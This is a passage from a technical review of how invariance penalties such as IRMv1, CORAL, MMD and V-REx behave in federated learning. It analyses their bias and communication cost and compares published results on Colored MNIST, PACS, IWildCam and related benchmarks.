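IRMv1 also loses force when a client holds several environments and treats them as one. Suppose the slopes in two environments are $+0.4$ and $-0.4$. Computed separately, the penalties are 0.16 each, with a mean of 0.16. A client that holds an equal mix and treats it as one environment computes a slope of 0 and a penalty of 0. In general, if environment $e$ makes up a share $p_e$ of the client's data,

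$$\sum_e p_e\, g_e^2 - \Big(\sum_e p_e\, g_e\Big)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(g_e),$$

so the missing part of the penalty is the variance of the slope between the client's environments.

If every client has the same mix of environments, the penalty is zero at the ERM solution, apart from sampling noise. A model that minimises the pooled risk has an average slope of zero, because otherwise rescaling would improve it, and clients with the same mix all have that same slope. A method that treats each client as an environment therefore works best when the clients differ most, which is also when client drift is worst.

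The client can fix this by recording which domain each example came from and computing one bracket per domain. A hospital with several imaging centres could probably do this, but a phone might have no such labels. Tang and colleagues allow for clients with several domains, but they still treat each client's whole dataset as one environment when training the shared model. In their experiments each client has a single training domain, so the problem does not arise.

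### MMD and CORAL need pairs

MMD and CORAL compare pairs of domains, so their local versions are identical to FedAvg when no client has more than one domain.

Clients with several domains can compute some of the pairs. In the benchmark's code dataset, 100 clients with about 55 repositories each can form about 1,485 pairs per client, or 148,500 in total, which is about 1% of the roughly 15 million pairs in the pooled penalty. The missing pairs would matter less if clients shared domains, because making A and B alike on one client and B and C alike on another also makes A and C alike. But when the domains are fully separated across clients, nothing links one client's domains to another's, so each client could match its own domains perfectly while the groups stay far apart.

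If each domain is spread over all clients, every client can form every pair, but from very few examples. Bai and colleagues assign client $c$ the following number of examples from domain $d$, where $n_d$ is the size of the domain, $C$ the number of clients and $m_d$ the number of clients that hold domain $d$ under full separation:

$$n_{d,c}(\lambda) = \lambda\,\frac{n_d}{C} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{n_d}{m_d}\,\mathbb{1}[c \text{ is one of those } m_d \text{ clients}].$$

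Their version of PACS has about 1,875 cartoons and 3,143 sketches for training. At $\lambda = 1$, each of the 100 clients gets about 19 cartoons and 31 sketches. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a client gets about 48 images from its main domain and two or three from the other. The local CORAL penalty then compares two covariance matrices of 2,048 features, one of them estimated from at most three images, so it can hardly measure how cartoons differ from sketches.

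### The cost of comparing clients

A cross-client penalty restores the missing pairs, provided that clients send a summary of their features. For CORAL, the summary is the covariance matrix, plus the means in the versions that match those too. The ResNet-50 network in the benchmark has 2,048 features, and a symmetric matrix of that size has

$$\frac{2048 \times 2049}{2} = 2{,}098{,}176$$

distinct entries. That is less than a tenth of the network's roughly 25 million parameters, which the client sends anyway. For DistilBERT, the benchmark's model for online comments, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, less than 1% of the model's size.

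The clients do not need one another's matrices. With $K$ clients that hold one domain each, the derivative of client $k$'s terms with respect to its own covariance is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial C_k} \sum_{j\neq k} \| C_k - C_j \|_F^2 = 2K\,(C_k - \bar C),$$

where $\bar C$ is the average of all $K$ matrices. The server can therefore return only the average. Each client computes the part of the gradient that runs through its own features, and the parts add up to the gradient of the pooled penalty.

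MMD with a Gaussian kernel has no exact summary of fixed size, because the term $\mathbb{E}[k(Z,V)]$ compares individual examples from two domains. One solution is to send the feature vectors themselves, at 2,048 numbers per example. For up to 1,024 examples this is cheaper than a covariance matrix, but it exposes a separate record for every patient. The alternative is a standard approximation with random features. All clients draw the same random vectors $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_m$ from a normal distribution and the same random phases $u_1,\dots,u_m$ between 0 and $2\pi$, and compute

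$$\psi_j(z) = \sqrt{2/m}\,\cos(\omega_j^\top z + u_j).$$

The product $\psi(a)^\top\psi(b)$ approximates the kernel $k(a,b)$, so the squared distance between two clients' averages of $\psi$ approximates the squared MMD. Each client sends $m$ averages, perhaps a few thousand, regardless of how many examples it has. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

For both penalties, the server also needs a record of which clients share a domain. Without one, it will treat two clinics with the same scanner as different domains, and any gap it finds between them may be just sampling noise.

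### V-REx: one number per client

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a penalty that compares environments at almost no cost. Their method, V-REx, penalises differences in risk. A model that relies on traces of the scanner should do better in hospitals where those traces track the disease closely, so unequal risks may be a sign of a false cue. With $m$ environments, the objective is

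$$\sum_{e=1}^m R_e + \beta \operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m), \qquad \operatorname{Var} = \frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m (R_e-\bar R)^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean risk. The deviations $R_e - \bar R$ add up to zero, so the terms that contain $\nabla\bar R$ cancel, and the gradient is

$$\sum_{e=1}^m \Big[1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}(R_e - \bar R)\Big]\nabla R_e .$$

The penalty therefore only changes the weights of the clients' ordinary gradients. With one environment per client, each client sends its risk, the server returns the mean risk, and each client multiplies its gradient by the bracketed factor. The penalty needs only one number from each client, although Guo and colleagues list this method, too, among those that need shared data or representations.

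For example, let two clients have risks of 0.2 and 0.6. At $\beta = 5$ their weights are 0 and 2, so the first client's gradient has no effect on the update. At $\beta = 10$ the weights are $-1$ and 3, so training pushes the first client's risk up. Krueger and colleagues argue that raising the risk on some training environments can be necessary for good results on new ones. GroupDRO needs the same messages, since Tang and colleagues set its weights on the server from the clients' risks, but its weights cannot be negative.

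However, V-REx assumes that a good predictor has the same risk in every environment, so it penalises any difference in risk, even if one hospital simply has harder cases. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the causal predictor has a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone, with a weight of 1, has a risk of 1 in both. V-REx with a large $\beta$ therefore selects the effect, $X_2$, over the cause, $X_1$. Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in pooled linear experiments where the noise in the target differed between environments. In one of them, the average squared error in the weights on the effects was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.1 for IRM. On the four DomainBed datasets where they tested it, V-REx stayed within a point of ERM, so there is little pooled advantage for federated training to preserve.

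### Small samples inflate the IRMv1 penalty

The algebra so far treats each risk as an exact expectation. As Kamath and colleagues point out, IRMv1 in practice replaces it with an average over a sample. Let $\hat g$ be the slope that a client computes from $n$ examples, and let $s^2$ be the variance of the slope from one example to the next. Then $\hat g$ has mean $g$ and variance $s^2/n$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

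On average the estimated penalty is too large, and even a perfectly invariant model pays one.

Splitting a domain over many clients makes this worse. Suppose a domain has 5,000 examples, the true slope is 0.1 and $s = 1$. The true penalty is then 0.01, and the pooled estimate averages 0.0102. If 100 clients hold 50 examples each and the server averages their penalties, the result averages 0.03, two thirds of which is noise.

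The noise also changes which model training tends to produce. With squared error, one example contributes a slope of $2f(x)(f(x)-y)$. A model can reduce the variance of this slope without becoming more invariant, either by shrinking all its predictions towards zero or by memorising the labels, so that $f(x)=y$ on every training example.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a correction that works on a single client. Split the batch into two halves with no examples in common, compute the slopes $\hat g_A$ and $\hat g_B$, and use their product in place of the square. The errors in the two halves are independent, so

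$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_A\,\hat g_B] = g^2 .$$

The sample code in "Invariant Risk Minimization" avoids bias in the squared-gradient penalty by multiplying two gradients, one from the even-numbered examples of a batch and one from the odd-numbered examples. FedIPG squares a single local gradient, so its penalty keeps the bias.

The correction removes the bias but not the noise. With 50 examples per client and the numbers above, the product has a standard deviation of about 0.05, five times the true penalty, and can be negative. Averaging over 100 clients reduces the standard deviation to about 0.005, which is usable but still half the size of the penalty. Larger batches would also reduce the noise, but a client with 50 examples cannot enlarge its batches. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that larger batches made the gradient of IRM's penalty less noisy,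 but that the gradient was often too small to change the features much.

The correction also doesn't help once the model has memorised the client's data, because the slopes in both halves are then near zero. Krueger and colleagues found that training with plain ERM for long enough on Colored MNIST drove both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties towards zero, as the network fit its training data almost perfectly. They got the best results by raising the penalty weight after the network had learned useful features but before it began to memorise. With 50 images per client, that window is probably short. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) found that with too little data per environment, IRMv1 could miss the invariant predictor even with a penalty close to zero.

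### Shared statistics go out of date

Local steps cause a further problem for a cross-client penalty. The average covariance $\bar C$ describes the features of the model that the server sent out. Every client's model changes after one local step, but $\bar C$ stays the same until the next exchange.

A model with a single feature, $\theta x$, shows how much this can matter. Suppose $x$ has variance 1 on one client and 4 on the other, and $\theta$ starts at 1. The feature variances then average 2.5 and differ by 3. If each client ignores the risk and trains until its own feature variance matches that average, which is held fixed, the first raises $\theta$ to 1.58 and the second lowers it to 0.79, making both penalties zero. But when the server averages the two models, it gets $\theta = 1.19$, so the feature variances are 1.4 and 5.6 and the gap has grown to 4.2. Each client found a featuriser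 that suited its own data, although the penalty was meant to find one for both.

V-REx has a milder version of the problem. If the server fixes a client's weight for the whole round and that weight is positive, a long local run ends at the client's own ERM solution, because multiplying a loss by a positive number does not move its minimum. If the weight is negative, the client's risk may grow without limit. It is safer to fix only $\bar R$ and let the client minimise $R_k + \frac{\beta}{m}(R_k-\bar R)^2$, so that the weight changes with the client's risk, although $\bar R$ still goes out of date during the round. With two clients, $\beta = 10$ and $\bar R = 0.4$, a client then stops at a risk of 0.3, if its model can reach that value.

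Guo and colleagues accept some staleness in their own method, which compares gradients between clients. The server averages the clients' gradients once per round, and the clients hold that average fixed during all their local steps. Computing fresh statistics at every step would require communication at every step, which would eliminate the savings FedAvg was designed to provide.

The table shows what survives of each penalty when clients take one local step per round and label their examples by domain.

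| Penalty | Sent besides the model | One domain per client | Several domains per client | One domain over many clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | nothing | all of it | all of it | all of it, with more upward bias unless corrected |
| MMD or CORAL, local | nothing | nothing | pairs on the same client | nothing, unless clients also hold other domains |
| CORAL, cross-client | covariances and means (about 2.1 million numbers per domain for ResNet-50) | all pairs | all pairs | all pairs, once the server combines clients that share a domain |
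| Gaussian MMD, cross-client | feature vectors, or a few thousand random-feature averages per domain | all pairs (approximately, with random features) | the same | the same, once the server combines clients that share a domain |
| V-REx | one risk per domain | all of it | all of it | all of it, once the server combines clients that share a domain |

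## Experiments with planted false cues

When data is split across clients, the IRMv1 penalty still measures what it does in centralised training if each client holds one environment and takes few local steps. To test whether training then finds an invariant model, several groups planted a misleading cue in the training data, made it stronger on some clients than on others, and reversed it in the test data.

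### Colored MNIST

Most of these experiments derive from Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues built it in three steps from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits.

1. Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random quarter of the labels are flipped, which gives the final label.
3. The image is coloured red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but with probability $p$ it gets the other colour. The value of $p$ is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

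A model that uses only the colour is right with probability $1-p$, so it scores 80% and 90% in training and 10% in the test. A model that recognises every digit and ignores the colour scores 75% everywhere, the best possible score without colour, because a quarter of the final labels contradict the digit. (A model that predicted the opposite of what the colour indicates would score 90% in the test, but nothing in the training data supports that rule.) Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, so ERM relies on colour.

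With pooled data, ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in testing. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, and a model trained on grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

The test score alone doesn't show how well a model recognises digits, because a model can also gain from a reversed cue by betting against it. Let $S$ be a model's accuracy on images whose colour matches the label, and $D$ its accuracy on the other images. Its overall accuracy is then

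$$A(p) = (1-p)\,S + p\,D,$$

which is a straight line in $p$. At $p=0.5$ the colour carries no information, so $A(0.5)$ shows what the model can do without its help. The training score belongs to an average $p$ of 0.15 and the test score to $p=0.9$, and the line through them gives

$$A(0.5) \approx A_{\text{train}} + 0.47\,(A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{train}}).$$

The estimate is about 55% for pooled ERM, 69% for IRM and 73% for the grey model. It is somewhat too high for a model that has memorised training images.

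### IRM as a game between clients

*FL Games*, by Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, adapts a method from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) to federated learning. Each of the $K$ clients owns a classifier $w^k$, and predictions come from the ensemble, which averages the outputs of all the classifiers. Every client adjusts its own classifier to lower the ensemble's risk on its own data:

$$w^k \in \arg\min_{w'} R^k\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\big(w' + \textstyle\sum_{q\neq k} w^q\big)\circ\Phi\Big) \quad\text{for every client } k.$$

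The game is at equilibrium when no client can lower its risk by changing only its own classifier. A client that is free to choose any classifier can make the average equal any classifier, so at equilibrium the average must already be the best one for every client, which is IRM's condition. Unlike IRMv1, the method needs no penalty weight.

One version learns the features $\Phi$ together with the classifiers. The other fixes $\Phi$ to the raw input, so each client's classifier is a complete network.

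An equilibrium may not exist if the clients' best classifiers differ. Suppose each client's classifier has a single weight, on colour, and both weights start at 0. Client A's risk is lowest when the average of the two weights is 1. Client B's risk is lowest when the average is 2, because colour follows the label more closely in its data.

- A moves first and sets its weight to 2, which makes the average 1.
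- B sets its weight to 2, and the average becomes 2.
- A drops to 0, B rises to 4, A drops to −2, B rises to 6, and so on.

The average keeps jumping between 1 and 2 while the two weights move further and further apart. Gupta and colleagues describe the same pattern in neural networks, where the classifier of the client with the stronger cue becomes positively correlated with colour, the other client's classifier becomes negatively correlated with it, and training accuracy oscillates.

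They made three changes to the original game. The first lets all clients move at once. In the original, clients take turns, so a round of moves takes longer with every client that joins. Parallel moves can make the oscillation worse, however. In the example above, the average would jump between 3 and 0 if both clients moved at once. (In the experiments a move is normally one gradient step on a small batch, so the swings should be milder.)

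The second change adds a memory, so each client responds to the other clients' past classifiers as well as their latest ones, which smooths out sudden moves. With a memory of five past classifiers, accuracy on Colored MNIST oscillated about once every 50 rounds instead of at every step.

The third change is that each client computes the gradient for the features $\Phi$ over its whole dataset, instead of a small batch, and the server takes one step along the weighted sum of these gradients. This is the same step that pooled training would take, so the features do not drift. According to the later workshop version of *FL Games*, this change and the memory together roughly halved the number of rounds.

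Clients exchange more here than under FedAvg. They send feature gradients to the server, and each receives every other client's classifier. The final model is also an ensemble, so with fixed features and 100 clients, a hospital would have to store and run 100 networks.

### What the games learned

The main experiments split the training images equally between two training clients. Colored Fashion MNIST replaces the digits with clothes and footwear. In Spurious CIFAR10, the task is to classify photographs as vehicles or animals, and the cue is a small black square in the top left or top right corner. All three datasets have the same label noise and the same values of $p$, so 75% is the ceiling on each. The table gives the range over eight variants of the game, in per cent. The last two columns are estimates from the line $A(p)$.

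| Dataset | FedAvg, test | Games, test | FedAvg, cue uninformative | Games, cue uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.5 | 63.8–68.3 | 51 | 60–65 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 13.3 | 68.4–71.8 | 52 | 68–74 |
| Spurious CIFAR10 | 13.1 | 45.5–52.1 | 52 | 48–55 |

The fashion result is the most convincing because training and test accuracy are close to each other and to the ceiling, as expected of a model that ignores colour and recognises the clothes.

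On Colored MNIST, all eight variants scored higher in the test than in training. The variant with the best test score, 68.3%, scored only 52.9% in training. An invariant model would have equal scores, so these models must to some extent have predicted the opposite of what the colour indicated in training. The stopping rule probably contributed, because Gupta and colleagues waited until the oscillations had settled and then stopped once the training accuracy fell below a chosen threshold. On this dataset, low training accuracy tends to mean that the model does not follow the colour, but preferring such a model requires knowing that the colour is misleading. IRM had the same model selection problem on this dataset in DomainBed.

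On Spurious CIFAR10, the games' gain of more than 30 points over FedAvg is misleading, because their 52% accuracy is close to chance for two classes of similar size. The trained models stopped relying on the black square but learned little about how to tell vehicles from animals. The later version of the paper reports a higher best score, 54.7%, which is still close to chance.

Runs with five or ten classes, each with its own misleading colour, are better evidence that the games can learn shapes. Test accuracy was between 68% and 71%, whereas guessing would give 20% with five classes and 10% with ten.

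FedAvg may also be a weak baseline. The workshop version adds FedProx, which penalises the distance between a client's model and the server's, and FedBN, which keeps some normalisation layers on the client. Neither is designed to find invariant features, yet FedProx scored 29.3% on Colored MNIST and FedBN scored 47.2%. Both reached over 99% training accuracy, so they had memorised noisy labels, whereas FedAvg reached only 84.5%. Differences in training length may therefore explain part of the gap between the baselines.

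Judged by test scores on Colored MNIST, the games preserve the advantage that IRM has with pooled data. IRM gained 50 points over ERM with pooled data, and the games gained 51 to 56 points over FedAvg. With an uninformative cue, the estimated gains are about 14 points for pooled IRM and 9 to 14 for the games. These numbers come from different algorithms in different papers, but they suggest that most of the advantage can survive when there are two clients and each is an environment.

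### More clients and more local work

Gupta and colleagues also divided the data among 2, 3, 5 and 10 clients, with $p$ spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3. The number of rounds to equilibrium rose sharply with the number of clients when they took turns, but not when they moved in parallel, which also gave similar or higher test accuracy. Ten clients are still few for federated learning, and the cue's strength differed for each one.

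In another experiment with fixed features, clients took more gradient steps per move, up to a full pass through their data. Training became steadier, but test accuracy on Colored MNIST fell as the number of local steps increased. The one-weight example suggests that this happens because a client that fully optimises its classifier moves the ensemble to the best solution for its own data, which on Colored MNIST relies on colour.

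*FL Games* cites a guarantee from *Linear Regression Games* (2020) that the game converges and generalises well even with more local work. The guarantee applies to linear regression, so it doesn't cover the neural networks in these experiments.

### Sending features or sharing data

Francis, Tenison and Rish (2021), in *Towards Causal Federated Learning For Enhanced Robustness and Privacy*, applied the IRM penalty more directly. In their main method, CausalFed, each client sends the server the features and label of every example. The server computes the loss and the IRM penalty over all clients and sends back the gradient. Sending features and labels reveals far more than sending a model update, and it isn't needed to compute the IRMv1 penalty when each client is treated as one environment.

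Because of this privacy concern, they also tried CausalFedGSD, in which the server gives every client a small shared dataset that contains several environments. Each client treats its own data as one more environment, computes the penalty locally and sends back only its model. This requires a suitable dataset that everyone is allowed to see.

They tested both methods on Colored MNIST with two clients and 2,000 images per client. They also used images of digits and clothes, rotated by 0 to 60 degrees in training and by 75 and 90 degrees in the test. These images had no planted link between rotation and label. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

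| Dataset | FedAvg | ERM, features sent | IRM, features sent | IRM, shared dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 11.0 | 10.2 | 60.3 | 52.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 82.7 | 82.9 | 89.1 | 83.1 |
| Rotated Fashion MNIST | 72.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 70.2 |

The second column is a control, with the same exchange of features as the third but no penalty. It scores about the same as FedAvg, so the penalty accounts for the gains in the third column. Those gains are large when the cue is reversed and much smaller for rotation. With the shared dataset, IRM keeps most of its gain on Colored MNIST but is level with FedAvg on rotated digits and below it on rotated clothes. Francis and colleagues do not report variation between runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

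They also replaced the IRM penalty with the distance between the features of randomly paired examples from different clients. This penalty scored higher than IRM on all three datasets when clients sent features, reaching 65.6% on Colored MNIST.

Francis and colleagues also report a privacy benefit. On Colored MNIST, an attack that guesses whether an example was in the training data was right 56.9% of the time against the IRM model and 79.2% of the time against the FedAvg model. But the attack targets the trained model, so it does not measure what the server could learn from the features and labels it receives in every round.

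### A personal model for each client

A client may have harmless peculiarities that are worth keeping, such as a user's handwriting, as well as false cues. Tang and colleagues therefore train a shared IRM model $\nu$ and a personal model $\theta_i$ for each client $i$. The personal model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}^i_{\text{IRM}}(\theta_i) + \rho\,\|\theta_i - \nu\|^2,$$

where the first term is the IRMv1 objective on the client's own data and $\rho$ sets how close the personal model stays to the shared one. Clients send only their copies of the shared model, as in FedAvg, and the personal models stay local.

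The cue agreed with the label in 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of the images on four clients. Each client's harmless peculiarity was its own rotation of the coloured digits or clothes. In WaterBird, the third dataset, the cue was the land or water background, and each client had different species of bird. The table gives accuracies for two of the five test conditions, one where the cue is mostly reversed (it agrees with the label in 10% of cases) and one where it is uninformative (50%).

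| Dataset | Agreement in test | FedAvg | Shared IRM | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated Colored MNIST | 10% | 20.8 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| Rotated Colored MNIST | 50% | 54.1 | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| Rotated Colored Fashion MNIST | 10% | 10.7 | 47.4 | 51.7 |
| Rotated Colored Fashion MNIST | 50% | 50.5 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| WaterBird | 10% | 51.3 | 62.8 | 71.2 |
| WaterBird | 50% | 59.3 | 63.4 | 75.8 |

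On the coloured digits, IRM's accuracy stayed between 51.2% and 52.2% in all five conditions, barely above guessing between two classes. Tang and colleagues take such stable scores as a sign of an invariant predictor, but guessing would also produce them. With an uninformative cue, IRM scored three points below FedAvg.

WaterBird gives better evidence, since IRM beats FedAvg there even when the background carries no information. However, GroupDRO does about as well, averaging 64.4% over the five conditions to IRM's 64.1%. The personal models average 74.0%, but their test images show the same species as the client's training images. A new hospital would have no personal model, so the shared model's smaller gain is the relevant one for testing on an unseen domain.

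Tang and colleagues also tried ordinary ways of personalising the shared IRM model. Fine-tuning it on each client's data lowered its accuracy on the coloured digits with the reversed cue from 51.5% to 21.4%, almost exactly FedAvg's score. Keeping the personal model close to the shared one, without a local IRM penalty, gave 31.2%. A hospital that fine-tunes an invariant model on its own scans could make it rely on a false cue in the same way.

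### A penalty for edge devices

Hao and colleagues tested FedIPG, a close relative of IRMv1 in which clients exchange only models, on images of digits in which the digit, the background or both had one of ten colours. Colour correlated with the label in the training data, but this correlation changed in the test data. The table compares the test accuracy (in per cent) of FedIPG with that of FedAvg and that of ERM on pooled data, using a small fully connected network.

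| Coloured part | Pooled ERM | FedAvg | FedIPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 55.8 | 45.7 | 64.0 |
| Background | 52.8 | 49.7 | 62.8 |
| Both | 66.5 | 52.8 | 62.1 |

FedIPG beats FedAvg by 9 to 18 points. It also beats pooled ERM in two cases, but not when the whole image is coloured, where results vary by about four points between runs. The rows are not comparable with one another because Hao and colleagues set a target accuracy of 60% and used as much data as each case needed to reach it, from 5 clients with 600 images each to 20 clients with 2,000 each. They did not test the penalty on pooled data, so $G_{\text{pooled}}$ is unknown.

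Unlike the other three groups, Hao and colleagues also tested their method, FedIPG, on standard image sets without a planted cue. With 5 clients, FedIPG was only 0.4 points ahead of FedAvg on both PACS and VLCS (a collection of photographs from four sources). With 50 clients, it led by 3.4 points on PACS and 5.2 on VLCS. FedAvg's accuracy on PACS fell 15 points when the number of clients rose from 5 to 50, although the domains stayed the same. The penalty may therefore have helped mainly with the effects of splitting the data, such as client drift, and less with false cues. Hao and colleagues also found that a large penalty weight clearly hurt accuracy on the harder datasets.

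### The designer chooses the size of the gain

These experiments show that clients can learn to ignore a false cue together when the cue is strong, its strength differs from client to client, and there are few environments. They are poor evidence of how much a penalty would gain on natural data, because the experimenter decides what happens to the cue in the test. On Colored MNIST, a model that follows the colour scores $1-p$ and a perfect invariant model scores 0.75, so the invariant model's advantage is

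$$0.75 - (1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The invariant model's advantage in accuracy is 65 points at $p=0.9$ and 25 points at $p=0.5$. At $p=0.15$, the average in training, it is 10 points worse than the plain model. Similarly, if a new hospital's scanner left the same traces as the scanners used in training, a model that ignored those traces would be less accurate than one that used them.

Success also depends on the training environments. IRMv1 fails in a two-bit example by Kamath and colleagues that has the same design as Colored MNIST but less label noise and a slightly weaker cue. *FL Games* keeps the label noise at 25% on every client in all its experiments.

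None of the four groups tested MMD or CORAL, both of which could do harm on Colored MNIST. If the two labels are equally common, half of the images are red in every environment, whatever the value of $p$. A model that uses only colour therefore incurs no penalty, and neither does one that uses only the digit. A model that uses both does, because the correlation between them differs between environments. With values coded as $\pm1$, it is $0.5\,(1-2p)$, which is 0.3 in one training environment and 0.4 in the other. A heavy penalty can push the model to drop one feature, and keeping colour gives the lower training loss. Matching the features separately for each label would avoid this, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, but it would fail if some digits were more common in one environment than in another.

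## The 100-client benchmark: tests on unseen domains

In tests with planted cues, the experimenter decides how much a penalty can gain. Bai and colleagues instead used standard datasets, most of them from real applications, to compare IRM, MMD and CORAL with plain training on about 100 clients. Some scores differ by more than ten points between the paper's July 2023 preprint and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2024. In both versions, the penalties mostly tie with plain training or do worse on unseen domains, though it is less clear that the penalties themselves are the reason.

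### The design

The conference version covers 14 methods and seven datasets. Two of the datasets, CelebA and CivilComments, test known groups. The other five test unseen domains:

- **PACS:** drawings and photographs of the same kinds of object. The training domains are cartoons and sketches.
- **IWildCam:** animals photographed by camera traps, with 243 cameras as training domains. The score is macro F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones.
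- **Camelyon17:** tumour detection, with three training hospitals.
- **FEMNIST:** handwritten characters, where each of 2,586 writers is a domain.
- **Py150:** code completion, with 5,477 software repositories as training domains. The score is accuracy on the names of classes and methods.

Six of the methods come from training with pooled data: IRM, MMD, CORAL, GroupDRO, Mixup (which blends pairs of training examples) and Fish (which favours updates that suit several domains at once). Another three, including SCAFFOLD and FedProx, deal with differences between clients, and four were designed for federated domain generalisation. The last method, FedAvg with no penalty, is the baseline.

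Each client computes its penalty locally by running the pooled-data method on its own data, and the server averages the models. The documentation of the benchmark's code, *Benchmarking Algorithms for Domain Generalization in Federated Learning*, confirms this design, with every client method building on a common ERM class and every server method building on FedAvg. The benchmark therefore tests the simplest way to federate a penalty, not a version of MMD or CORAL that compares clients.

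The benchmark uses three values of λ: 1 (the same mix of domains on every client), 0.1 (close to full separation) and 0 (full separation). When there are more domains than clients, the partition algorithm takes the domains from largest to smallest and assigns each to the client with the fewest examples so far. When there are more clients than domains, it assigns each additional client to the domain with the most examples per client. Either way, clients end up with similar amounts of data.

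Bai and colleagues fixed the total computation and the number of communication rounds for each dataset. In the preprint, clients communicated after every pass through their data, for 50 rounds on PACS and IWildCam, 40 on FEMNIST and 10 on Py150. The researchers chose which round's model to keep based on performance on a validation domain in neither the training nor the test data. The conference version reports the mean and standard deviation of three runs, whereas the preprint reports the best of four.

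### How much there is to gain

The benchmark has two measures of difficulty. The first, $R_{\text{DG}}$, compares two ERM models on the test domain, one trained without that domain and one whose training data includes 80% of it:

$$R_{\text{DG}} = \frac{\text{score without the test domain in training}}{\text{score with it}}.$$

The second, $R_{\text{FL}}(\lambda)$, divides FedAvg's score by that of pooled ERM, both on new examples from the training domains. It isolates the cost of splitting the data. The preprint gives these values:

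| Dataset | $R_{\text{DG}}$ | $R_{\text{FL}}$, λ = 1 | $R_{\text{FL}}$, λ = 0.1 | $R_{\text{FL}}$, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| PACS | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IWildCam | 0.449 | 0.682 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Py150 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

On FEMNIST, unseen writers are no harder than known ones, so there is no gap for a penalty to reduce. On Py150, pooled ERM scores 68.3%, and training on the test repositories too would raise that to only about 70.5%. IWildCam is the only one of the four datasets where performance drops sharply on unseen domains. FedAvg also does badly there on cameras it was trained on, which suggests that training ended too early. Bai and colleagues' training curves support this explanation, since they show that every method struggled to converge on IWildCam.

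### Two or three images from the other domain

On PACS at λ = 0.1, a client has about 48 images from one domain and only two or three from the other, so the local CORAL penalty depends on a covariance matrix estimated from those two or three images.

A simple case shows how poor the estimate is. Suppose the two domains have exactly the same feature distribution, with $d$ independent normal features of variance 1. The true penalty is 0. With $m_1$ images from one domain and $m_2$ from the other, the estimated penalty is on average

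$$\frac{1}{4}\Big(1+\frac1d\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{m_1-1}+\frac{1}{m_2-1}\Big).$$

For 48 and 3 images this is about 0.13, and for 48 and 2 it is about 0.26. If every feature truly had variance 2 in one domain and 1 in the other, the true penalty with 2,048 features would be $1/(4d)$, or about 0.0001. The noise is about a thousand times larger. Independent features are an extreme case, and the correlations in real features make the noise smaller relative to a real difference. As with the IRMv1 penalty, a model can reduce this noise by shrinking its features, without making the domains more alike.

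But small samples explain less at λ = 1, where a client has about 19 cartoons and 31 sketches and the same formula gives 0.02. For a pooled batch with 16 images from each domain, the formula gives 0.03, so a client's estimate is no noisier than the one that pooled training uses at every step. A client does see the same 50 images in every round and may memorise them, while pooled batches keep changing. Still, if the penalties do much worse than ERM at λ = 1, the number of images per covariance matrix is unlikely to be the main reason.

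### PACS and IWildCam

The penalties do worst on these two datasets. On PACS at λ = 0.1, the conference version has ERM at 95.5% and all three penalties at about 85.6%. On IWildCam at λ = 1, ERM has a macro F1 of 29.8% and the penalties have between 18.5% and 19.6%. The preprint's scores show how the comparison changes between pooled and split data (accuracy for PACS and macro F1 for IWildCam, in per cent):

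| Dataset | Data | ERM | IRM | MMD | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | pooled | 83.8 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| PACS | λ = 1 | 87.7 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| PACS | λ = 0.1 | 91.4 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| IWildCam | pooled | 27.3 | 16.7 | 31.3 | 32.7 |
| IWildCam | λ = 1 | 17.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| IWildCam | λ = 0.1 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.3 |

Taken at face value, the PACS rows are the clearest case of penalties losing their advantage. $G_{\text{pooled}}$ is about 8 points for each penalty, but $G_{\text{split}}$ is −6 points at λ = 1 and between −28 and −37 points at λ = 0.1.

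There are reasons to doubt both results in that comparison. The pooled ERM model looks weak. All six adapted methods beat it, including Mixup and GroupDRO, which don't match features, and a gain that every method shares probably comes from something other than the penalties. The penalised models also score above about 87% (83.8/0.960), which is what $R_{\text{DG}}$ implies for an ERM model that has trained on most of the test domain. The shortfall at λ = 0.1 is 10 points in the conference version, about a third of the preprint's figure.

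ERM itself improves on PACS when the data is split, from 83.8% with pooled data to 93.8% at λ = 0, where each client has only cartoons or only sketches. Client drift should have the opposite effect, and Bai and colleagues call the result surprising. They warn that evaluating on PACS alone could be misleading, because performance on the more realistic datasets falls as the clients become more different.

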